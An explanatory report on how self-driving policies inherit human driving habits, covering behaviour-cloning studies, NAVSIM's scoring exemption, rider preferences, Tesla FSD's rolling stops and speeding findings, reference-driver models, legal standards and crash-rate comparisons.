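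A machine with quicker reactions should therefore probably use the shorter gap only when nobody is close behind. Keeping the longer gap all the time would take up road space and encourage other drivers to cut in. If a human demonstrator leaves more room when tailgated, the habit is worth copying, but a policy can learn it only if the recordings include a rear view.

### What policies learn from recorded driving

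The best-known failure of cloned drivers is that they learn to stay stopped. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the system records ten moments per second, the car is about to move in only one of the 300 recorded moments. A policy that ignores the light and predicts "stay still" whenever the car's speed is zero is right in the other 299, but on the road it may never start moving again after a stop.

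The demonstrator in that study was a program with full information about the simulated town, so the problem did not come from a timid person. The program paused because of the red light, but the policy learned the wrong reason for pausing. Cowling's robot arm, which waited in front of the ball because its operator had, failed in much the same way. Codevilla and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues.

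In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021), a planner trained on highway recordings reproduced the driver's main pattern but not the quicker adjustments around it, because its training minimised average squared error. A directly cloned policy drifted out of its lane within a few seconds.

A more cautious demonstrator can produce a less safe policy. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained policies on the driving of a rule-based program in the CARLA simulator. The program had access to every pedestrian's position, so it slowed down for someone about to step into the road even when a parked car still hid them from the camera. The researchers adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, stopping about 4 metres from the pedestrian, who was visible by then. Policies trained on the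 new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the program's own collision rate did not change.

Zimmerlin and colleagues suggest that the later braking gave the policy a clear cue, a visible pedestrian directly ahead. To imitate the early braking, the policy had to predict when someone might appear. In one failure at night, the headlights revealed a pedestrian only a few images before the collision. The program would have braked earlier, so the policy had no examples of braking that late.

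The early braking was noise for a learner that couldn't see through parked cars. Human drivers cause a milder version of this problem when they slow down for a siren or for a school they remember round the corner. Having drivers deliberately brake late would be a poor remedy with real pedestrians, so giving the policy more of the information the driver used would be better.

*LEAD* (2025) tested this idea more broadly by narrowing the differences between the information available to the simulated expert and what the learner's sensors could detect. The resulting policy scored 95 on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tests, compared with 84 for the best policy in Zimmerlin and colleagues' paper. It also more than doubled the previous best results on two benchmarks with longer routes. Part of the gain may come from other changes to the model and the data.

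### Human likeness and collisions

Policies that imitate drivers also control the other cars in the simulators where engineers test self-driving systems. These policies should drive like people without crashing too often. Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*, compared ways to do both at a real roundabout. They trained on 1,200 short recorded scenes and tested on 128 new ones, each 15 seconds long. The policies controlled only the car's movement along its route, not its steering.

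The researchers compared behaviour cloning with adversarial imitation, which trains a policy to pass as human to a second network that is trained to detect it. Other policies learned only from a reward for making progress and a penalty for colliding. The policy in the last row combines adversarial imitation with that reward and penalty, using a method that removes conflicts between the two goals during training. "Mixed traffic" means the policy trained both with cars that replayed their recorded movements and with cars that reacted to it.

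| Training | Error from the human's path over 15 s | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 13.16 m | 86% | 82% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.66 m | 40% | 78% |
| Reward only | 8.13 m | 17% | 40% |
| Reward only, mixed traffic | 6.38 m | 17% | 21% |
| Imitation and reward, mixed traffic | 4.65 m | 10% | 32% |

Adversarial imitation stayed closer to the human's path than reward-only training but crashed more. Behaviour cloning did worst on both measures, and the combined policy did best on both in replayed traffic. When the other cars reacted, the combined policy crashed more often than the reward-only policy with the same mix of traffic, so some of the trade-off between following the human's path and avoiding crashes remained.

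These collision rates are weak evidence of how carefully the recorded people drove. Koeberle and colleagues note that driving datasets generally lack dangerous demonstrations, so a perfect copy would hardly ever crash. The policies drifted into situations the people had avoided, where there was no margin to copy. Some collisions were unavoidable because a replayed car cannot brake for a policy that drives slower than the human did.

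Simulated drivers can also be too much alike. Engineers adjust the settings of a traffic model until its driving resembles recordings. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, prove that one common way of doing this removes real variation. It compares each simulated run with a recorded one and averages the squared errors. For a single measurement, such as headway, the expected result is

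(difference in means)² + simulated variance + real variance

If real headways have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, a simulator that matches their mean and spread has a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. A simulator in which every driver keeps the average headway has an error of 0.25, so it appears twice as good. But a self-driving car tested in it would never encounter a tailgater or a very cautious driver.

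Zhou and colleagues recommend the energy score when engineers can't calculate the model's exact probabilities. The score is the average distance between simulated and real runs, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated runs. Lower is better, and simulators score better when their variation matches the data. If the headways in the example follow a bell curve, the accurate simulator scores 0.28 and the uniform one 0.40. In tests on repeated drives by 11 people, the energy score predicted the range of behaviour better than the other simulation-based measures, but the models still varied less than the people.

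### How a benchmark turns habits into requirements

Human driving can influence a policy through how researchers score it as well as through its training data. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, gives a policy a recorded traffic scene and simulates the result of the policy's 4-second plan. The original paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), describes about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark's second version. Its score is a weighted average of measures including progress, time to collision and lane keeping, multiplied by penalties for causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction or disobeying a traffic light. If the recorded human broke one of these rules in the same scene, the benchmark cancels the policy's penalty for breaking it.

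Cao and colleagues had sensible reasons for this exception. A driver may have to enter the opposite lane briefly to pass a parked vehicle, and a map error can make legal driving look illegal. But the benchmark doesn't check why the human broke the rule, so if the driver cut a corner out of habit, the benchmark also excuses every policy tested on that scene. *CodeWAM* (2026) explains that the exemption covers the original recorded scenes but not the artificial continuations that NAVSIM generates from them.

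The exemption applies even when the policy deviates more than the human did. If the driver drifted slightly too far from the middle of the lane, a policy that strayed several metres would also avoid the lane-keeping penalty, unless it broke another rule.

In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same rule in the training data for GTRS-Dense, a driving model that learns to judge possible paths. For each of 103,288 scenes, a program labels 16,384 candidate paths as passing or failing various checks. If the human driver failed a check, the program marks every candidate as passing it. In 11,237 scenes (10.9%), this erased a distinction between good and bad paths that the model would otherwise have learned from.

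Most of these cases involved lane keeping. A path fails this check if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for 20 consecutive steps outside intersections. In a typical scene where the human failed the lane-keeping check, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates had also failed it before the program changed their labels. The human also failed the traffic-light check in 2,156 scenes. Some of these failures may be labelling errors, but the program treats them the same way as cases where the driver ran a red light.

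The trained model had trouble recognising good lane keeping in such scenes. Guo and colleagues measured how often it ranked a lane-keeping path above one that didn't keep to the lane, where guessing would give 50%. The typical figure was 71% in new scenes where the human had failed the check, and 98% in comparable scenes where the human had passed.

They then trained the model a little further with the original labels restored. Lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points in test scenes where the human had failed one of the checks, but the model's plans became less consistent from moment to moment. The benchmark's overall score did not clearly change, even with the exemption switched off, so a designer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to remove the human's habits from the labels.

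NAVSIM treats a human driver's rule-breaking as acceptable but slowness as a shortcoming. The exemption never applied to progress in the labels that Guo and colleagues examined, so a policy that copies a driver's slow approach to a crossing can lose points for it. Under the first version's rules, the human drivers themselves averaged only 0.88 out of 1 for progress. Time to collision is scored as pass or fail, so extra margin beyond the threshold earns nothing. The NAVSIM team also removed scenes where the human scored below 0.8 overall, which could exclude some unusually slow driving along with errors and bad driving.

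The record of what the human did can also be wrong. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* that numerical problems in some software installations could make the simulated car leave its intended path. When this happened to both the human's drive and the policy's, the human appeared to break a rule, and the policy then received credit for obeying it. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports separate scores from before and after an official correction to the human exemption because the two aren't directly comparable.

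Removing the exemption altogether would penalize policies for passing a parked van. It would be better to leave the disputed check out of that scene's score, or to have someone review why the human failed it. Reviewing 2,156 traffic-light failures is manageable, but reviewing nearly 10,000 lane-keeping failures would take much longer.

### Whether riders want a car that drives as they do

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people like cars that drive the way they do. Such a preference might make copying each owner's margins a reasonable specification for comfort, at least above the required margin. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator, then returned for a later session to ride in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the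 scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four tasks. On average, people preferred a more defensive style than the one they had demonstrated. In each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% had misidentified it. The correlation was 0.86 between preferred style and perceived own style, but only 0.40 between perceived and actual style.

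The preference for more caution was statistically clear on only two tasks. On another, several participants had left more room than even the defensive car, yet they preferred the defensive car. One of them, riding with a copy of their own driving, said it left more room than they would have. A car that copied this person's driving would therefore have reproduced a distance they apparently did not want.

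*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) also reports that people don't consistently prefer their own style. Only some participants in the simulator study did, while most favoured a passive style that adapted to traffic. People again had trouble identifying styles: 47% clearly noticed differences between them, 50% noticed some and 3% noticed none. Drivers who scored high for anxiety were less relaxed during the rides and trusted the automation less, so a style that suits most riders may still leave some uneasy.

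Neither study measured how safe the styles were. Basu and colleagues asked riders to rate comfort, safety and preference, so the safety ratings recorded how safe riders felt. The researchers' defensiveness score combined distances, headways and speeds, but did not count collisions or estimate their probability. A rider may feel comfortable 1 second behind another car because the car ahead never brakes hard during a 4-minute ride, while another rider may be tense at 3 seconds even though their car could stop in half that distance.

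Rider preferences are therefore better suited to choosing among safe margins than to setting the minimum. A designer could calculate the minimum from the car's response time and brakes, then let riders ask for more space but not less. The rider's choice would still affect the driver behind, who also depends on how gently the car brakes.

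## Self-driving cars on public roads and the standards they are held to

A self-driving car has to obey the law as well as satisfy its riders, and the law sometimes requires more caution than ordinary drivers show. For example, drivers must come to a complete stop at a stop sign, but according to Tesla's data almost none of them do. A car trained on their driving will tend to roll through stop signs too.

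### Rolling stops, by design and by imitation

In October 2020, Tesla released a version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), that rolled through some stop signs on purpose. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the feature. At junctions where traffic from every direction has to stop, the car could continue at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It stopped fully unless the driver had enabled the feature, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

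Stopping distance alone gives some support to this rule. A car travelling at 9 km/h that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 1 metre. But quick braking only protects people the software has detected. A full stop gives the software more time to detect someone it missed, and shows other drivers that the car is giving way.

Tesla knew of no crashes caused by its rolling-stop feature. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature with a software update. Engineers had written the rule for rolling stops, so they could list the conditions under which it applied and switch it off.

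Incomplete stops came up again in February 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 cars with FSD, partly because they might not stop completely at junctions and did not always follow speed limits. The part of the software that controlled the car was still largely hand-written code.

Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in August 2023. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written driving code and version 12 had almost none. Tesla had instead trained a network on video from its customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data fully stopped at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted. During the drive, the car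 slowed at one stop sign but still rolled over the line.

In 2020, Tesla's engineers decided when the car could roll through a junction without stopping. By 2023, the habit was in the recordings of human drivers, with no written conditions. Some of those drivers probably rolled only when they could see that the junction was empty, while others were impatient or not looking. A network trained on all of them could learn to roll where the view is poor, and engineers would have to discover this by testing because there is no rule to read.

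Musk's and Elluswamy's remarks are unusually direct evidence that a car on public roads learned a human habit, because they describe both the habit in the data and the effort to remove it. The rolled stop in the demonstration is much weaker evidence. Cars running the older software also failed to stop, so a single incomplete stop could have had another cause. Comparing the network's behaviour with and without the special training would be more convincing.

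### Correcting a habit by choosing examples

One way to teach a network to stop fully at stop signs is to change which drivers it learns from. If Elluswamy's figure is right, 100,000 recorded approaches to stop signs contain only 500 full stops. A designer could discard the other 99,500 recordings, or count each full stop 199 times to give full and rolling stops equal weight. A policy that sampled from the reweighted data would still roll through stop signs half the time. To raise the share of full stops to 95%, the designer would have to count each one almost 3,800 times.

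The reason for each stop matters too. If most of those 500 drivers stopped because another car was crossing, the policy could learn to stop for crossing traffic and keep rolling through empty junctions. The designer needs examples of drivers stopping only because of the sign, and these are even rarer.

Companies can pay drivers to supply demonstrations. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing in support of European approval, describes "Golden Manual" data collection, in which trained operators drive by hand to produce training examples. They had covered about 2 million miles in Europe. Tesla also writes that its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", so it does not present average driving as the standard. But someone has to decide which driving counts as high quality, and trained operators also have habits that the network could copy.

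Tesla's own results suggest that stop signs remained more difficult than most other situations. Between June and November 2025, it tested FSD repeatedly on fixed routes in six European cities. The system passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests (92.9%), the second-lowest pass rate among 24 kinds of test. A failure meant that the safety driver had taken over to keep the car safe or legal, so a slow roll that the driver tolerated could have counted as a pass. Some of the 191 failures may not have involved rolling, and Tesla classed none of them as safety-critical.

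### A Belgian test on low-speed streets

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested the supervised version of FSD over three days in July 2026. A driver using this version has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The group drove about 400 km, concentrating on streets where cars are supposed to go slowly. It published these results in September, in johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026):

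| Type of street | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in the Brussels region | Over the limit in 55% of sections, at an average of 44 km/h in those sections |
| Residential zones with a 20 km/h limit | Over the limit in 42% of cases |
| Cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists | Repeated attempts to overtake |

The group tested the car on six cycle streets, and it did not display the correct speed limit on any of them. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, adds that the supervising driver had to abort overtaking attempts several times.

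Driving at 44 km/h instead of 30 km/h removes much of the safety margin. With a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 7.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 15 metres from 44 km/h. If a child stepped out 10 metres ahead, the car could stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 44 km/h.

Yet the group also found that the car was generally careful and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them. Calling it a cautious or an aggressive driver would therefore hide the fact that it kept a generous margin in one respect and too small a margin in another.

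Tesla did not respond to Reuters, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Earlier that month, the company had released a study concluding that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, said the driver remains fully responsible. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved it in Europe, said it would consider the Belgian group's findings as part of its monitoring.

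### Other explanations for speeding

People often drive faster than 30 km/h in a 30 zone, so a network trained on their driving could well have learned to do the same, but the Belgian test does not show that it did.

The car may have had the wrong speed limit. Landymore reports that it displayed an incorrect limit in 90% of the zones and showed 50 km/h moments after recognising a 30 km/h sign. If the software also used the displayed limit to control the car, it would have treated 44 km/h as legal. The fault could lie in a map, or in how the software chooses between a map and a sign. Johanna.be suggests that the incorrect limit contributed to the speeding.

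Tesla's design choices could also explain it. Claims Journal reported in June 2026 that FSD in Europe has a "Speed Offset" that allows speeds above the legal limit and a "Contextual Max Speed" that adjusts to the flow of traffic. The European Transport Safety Council's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) asked the EU to reject both features. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's position on the offset is that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

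Electrek reports that, for American drivers, version 14 of Tesla's self-driving software replaced a driver-set offset from the speed limit with a series of profiles, from "Sloth", which stays below the limit, to "Mad Max". A recording of an American Tesla speeding is therefore weak evidence about the network's training unless it also shows which profile the driver had chosen.

In its European filing, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit when traffic conditions make a higher speed appropriate. To support the request, Tesla took 708 random samples in which the car was already exceeding the limit with another vehicle nearby. After Tesla excluded low speeds, 680 samples remained, and the car was faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic in only 12 of them.

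These samples do not show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla included only moments when the system was over the limit it had detected. The car's speed is also judged against that of other drivers. If everyone on a street was doing 44 km/h in a 30 zone, a Tesla doing 44 would count as a success. Other drivers' habits can therefore set the car's speed even if those drivers are not in its training data.

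The samples leave out empty streets, where there is no traffic to match. Johanna.be found that average speeds in the 30 zones were even higher when traffic flowed freely, so keeping up with busy traffic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Changing one thing at a time would help to separate these causes:

| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A habit learned from drivers | Retrain the network on people who kept to the limit |
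| The wrong speed limit | Supply the correct limit without retraining |
| The driver's setting | Repeat the drive with the offset at zero |
| A design that follows traffic | Repeat the drive on an empty street |

The causes can combine, so more than one change might slow the car. For example, a network may have learned to drive at 44 km/h on a certain kind of street, but do so only when the software allows it. An outside group can change the driver's setting and choose an empty street, but it needs Tesla's help to retrain the network.

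The same uncertainty affects a petition that NHTSA received on September 23, 2026, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis in the United States exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened the petition on October 9 to decide whether to grant or deny it, which is not a finding that the cars speed. The petition covers about 1,000 cars and came with links to three videos. The agency's summary lists no crashes or injuries.

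If a driverless taxi speeds past a school, the cause cannot be a driver who chose a faster setting, although the company could have chosen one. But school-zone limits often apply only at certain times, and the car has to detect when they do. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a 100-day road test in which FSD had trouble with time-restricted limits such as these. A car that does not detect the lower limit will speed past a school even if every driver in its training data slowed down.

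Tesla reported that FSD passed 649 of its 652 European school-zone tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scores also depend on how much the safety driver tolerates, and a system that handles European school zones may still misread American ones.

### Defining a driver instead of copying an average one

A company can also choose a reference driver, which is a defined model of a human driver, and test whether its car performs at least as well. Engineers or regulators use such models to judge automated cars. The model can include human reaction time but leave out human lapses.

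Suppose people respond to a braking car in 1 second when they are watching the road and in 3 seconds when they are distracted, which is 10% of the time. Their average response time is 1.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 24 metres in that time, but a distracted driver travels 60 metres before braking. If a self-driving car only has to match the average, it can seem adequate while being usually quick and occasionally very slow. If it is instead compared with a driver who always responds in 1 second, it must brake within 20 metres every time.

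In 2022 Waymo published a model of this kind called NIEON, named for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The modelled driver still needs as long as a human to respond. Waymo's researchers argued that people respond when events contradict what they expected, so the model's reaction time depends on how quickly the evidence builds up rather than being fixed. A car that brakes hard directly ahead is surprising almost at once, whereas one that drifts slowly across a lane line may look harmless for a second or more. The researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of real conflicts.

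Waymo then simulated a set of real fatal crashes in Arizona, replacing the driver who had to respond to another person's mistake. The attentive model prevented 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's automated driver prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The gap between the two is uncertain because Waymo ran the comparison itself and used a small number of crashes. But the model's result shows how demanding such a standard can be, since all of these crashes killed someone when a person was driving.

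In June 2026, Waymo presented ReD, a newer virtual driver it uses to help its robotaxis avoid accidents. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company likened ReD to a crash dummy for behaviour. Engineers can put the same virtual driver in every simulated conflict, as they put the same dummy in every test car, so a difference in the outcome comes from the situation or the car.

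A model of response time covers only what happens after a conflict begins, so another standard has to determine how fast the driver should have been going and how much room they should have left. For speed, Waymo (2025) used the posted limit. It analysed more than a million speed observations in Phoenix and San Francisco to estimate how much safer people would be if they obeyed the limit. Waymo treated human speeds as something to improve, whereas Tesla's comparison with surrounding traffic used them as the standard.

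A reference driver also works better as a minimum than as a target. A machine that can respond in 0.2 seconds gains nothing by waiting a full second, as the model driver does. People also still have to choose which human faults the model leaves out. A model driver who is sober and off the phone but has ordinary impatience would accept risks that a patient one would not.

### Careful and competent driving in law

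Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the existing test for careless driving, which compares a motorist's driving with what people would expect of a competent and careful driver.

This standard concerns how people ought to drive, so a common habit does not automatically meet it. Even if 99.5% of drivers roll through stop signs, a court could still decide that a careful driver would stop. But an engineer cannot put the phrase into a simulator. The Act specifies no response time or following distance, and leaves such details to the safety principles and the approval process for each vehicle.

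UN rules are more precise in some situations. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision. It requires a following gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. For vehicles that cut in, it includes a model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

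Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h. The model driver closes 6.4 metres before braking begins and another 3.6 metres before the speeds match, so the driver needs a gap of about 10 metres. The automated car is therefore expected to avoid a crash if the gap is 12 metres, but not if it is 8 metres, because the model driver would crash too. A machine that began to brake after 0.2 seconds would need only 4.7 metres, so it could avoid some crashes that count as unavoidable under this model.

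No such calculation exists for most of what careful drivers do, such as slowing down near a school or giving a wobbling cyclist more room. In January 2026, a working party approved a draft UN regulation for automated driving in general, which also refers to a competent and careful driver. The draft relies mainly on manufacturers' evidence, audits and tests to judge whether a car meets the standard.

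Supervised systems such as FSD fall under a different rule, UN Regulation No. 171. In its European filing, Tesla asked for exemptions from parts of the regulation, partly because it considers a network that imitates people "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". This objection is fair for rules about how software must reach a decision, but less persuasive for rules about behaviour, since anyone can measure whether a car stopped at a line or drove at 44 km/h, however it was trained.

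Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have tried to measure competent driving without reducing it to one model. *Is it safe for self-driving cars to hit the road yet?* (2024) describes how they collected rules from driving guides in several countries and compared them with motorway traffic filmed by drones. They also had people drive with an examiner from the Dutch driving-test authority beside them. TNO's Jeroen Hogema points out that a car programmed for the crowded streets of Lima would not do well in Utrecht, so any standard has to take local practice into account. But when the drone footage and the guide disagree, somebody still has to decide whether drivers are following a sensible local custom or a bad habit.

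### What crash records can show

Companies and regulators also judge automated cars by how often they crash. This needs a comparison group, which acts as another kind of reference driver, and the choice can change the result completely. Tesla's filing reports 0.118 major collisions per million miles for FSD on North American highways in 2025. It gives the following rates for Teslas that people drove themselves, with and without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking:

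| Comparison group on highways | Major collisions per million miles | FSD's rate compared with this group |
|---|---|---|
| North America, without active safety | 0.643 | 82% lower |
| North America, with active safety | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Europe, without active safety | 0.692 | 83% lower |
| Europe, with active safety | 0.117 | About the same |

The comparison with European drivers covers driving on two continents, and Tesla found that driving in Europe was already generally safer. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a closer comparison, made for the Dutch approval. RDW compared FSD test cars that had driven in Europe with the most recent Tesla models that met European safety rules but lacked FSD. It also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own.

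Even with a well-chosen comparison group, other differences remain. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures do not control for weather, congestion, time of day or the difficulty of the drive. If people switch FSD on when the road is easy and take over when it gets hard, its collision rate will make it look safer than it is. A person also supervised every mile, so the rate measures the car and driver together and leaves out crashes that the policy would have caused if the supervisor had not braked.

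Crash rates are poor evidence of where a car's safety margins came from. A car could roll through every stop sign and still rarely hit anyone because other drivers were paying attention. Its crash record would look much the same whether engineers had programmed the habit or the network had learned it from human drivers.

Records of ordinary driving would be more useful. Suppose two streets both have a limit of 30 km/h, and the drivers in the training data averaged 44 on one and 34 on the other. If the car had the correct limit and no other traffic around it, but still matched the drivers' speeds on these streets and on hundreds of similar pairs, it would probably have learned its speeds from those drivers. It might still have learned to respond to wide, open streets in general rather than to tolerate speeding specifically, and engineers would need different training examples to correct each.
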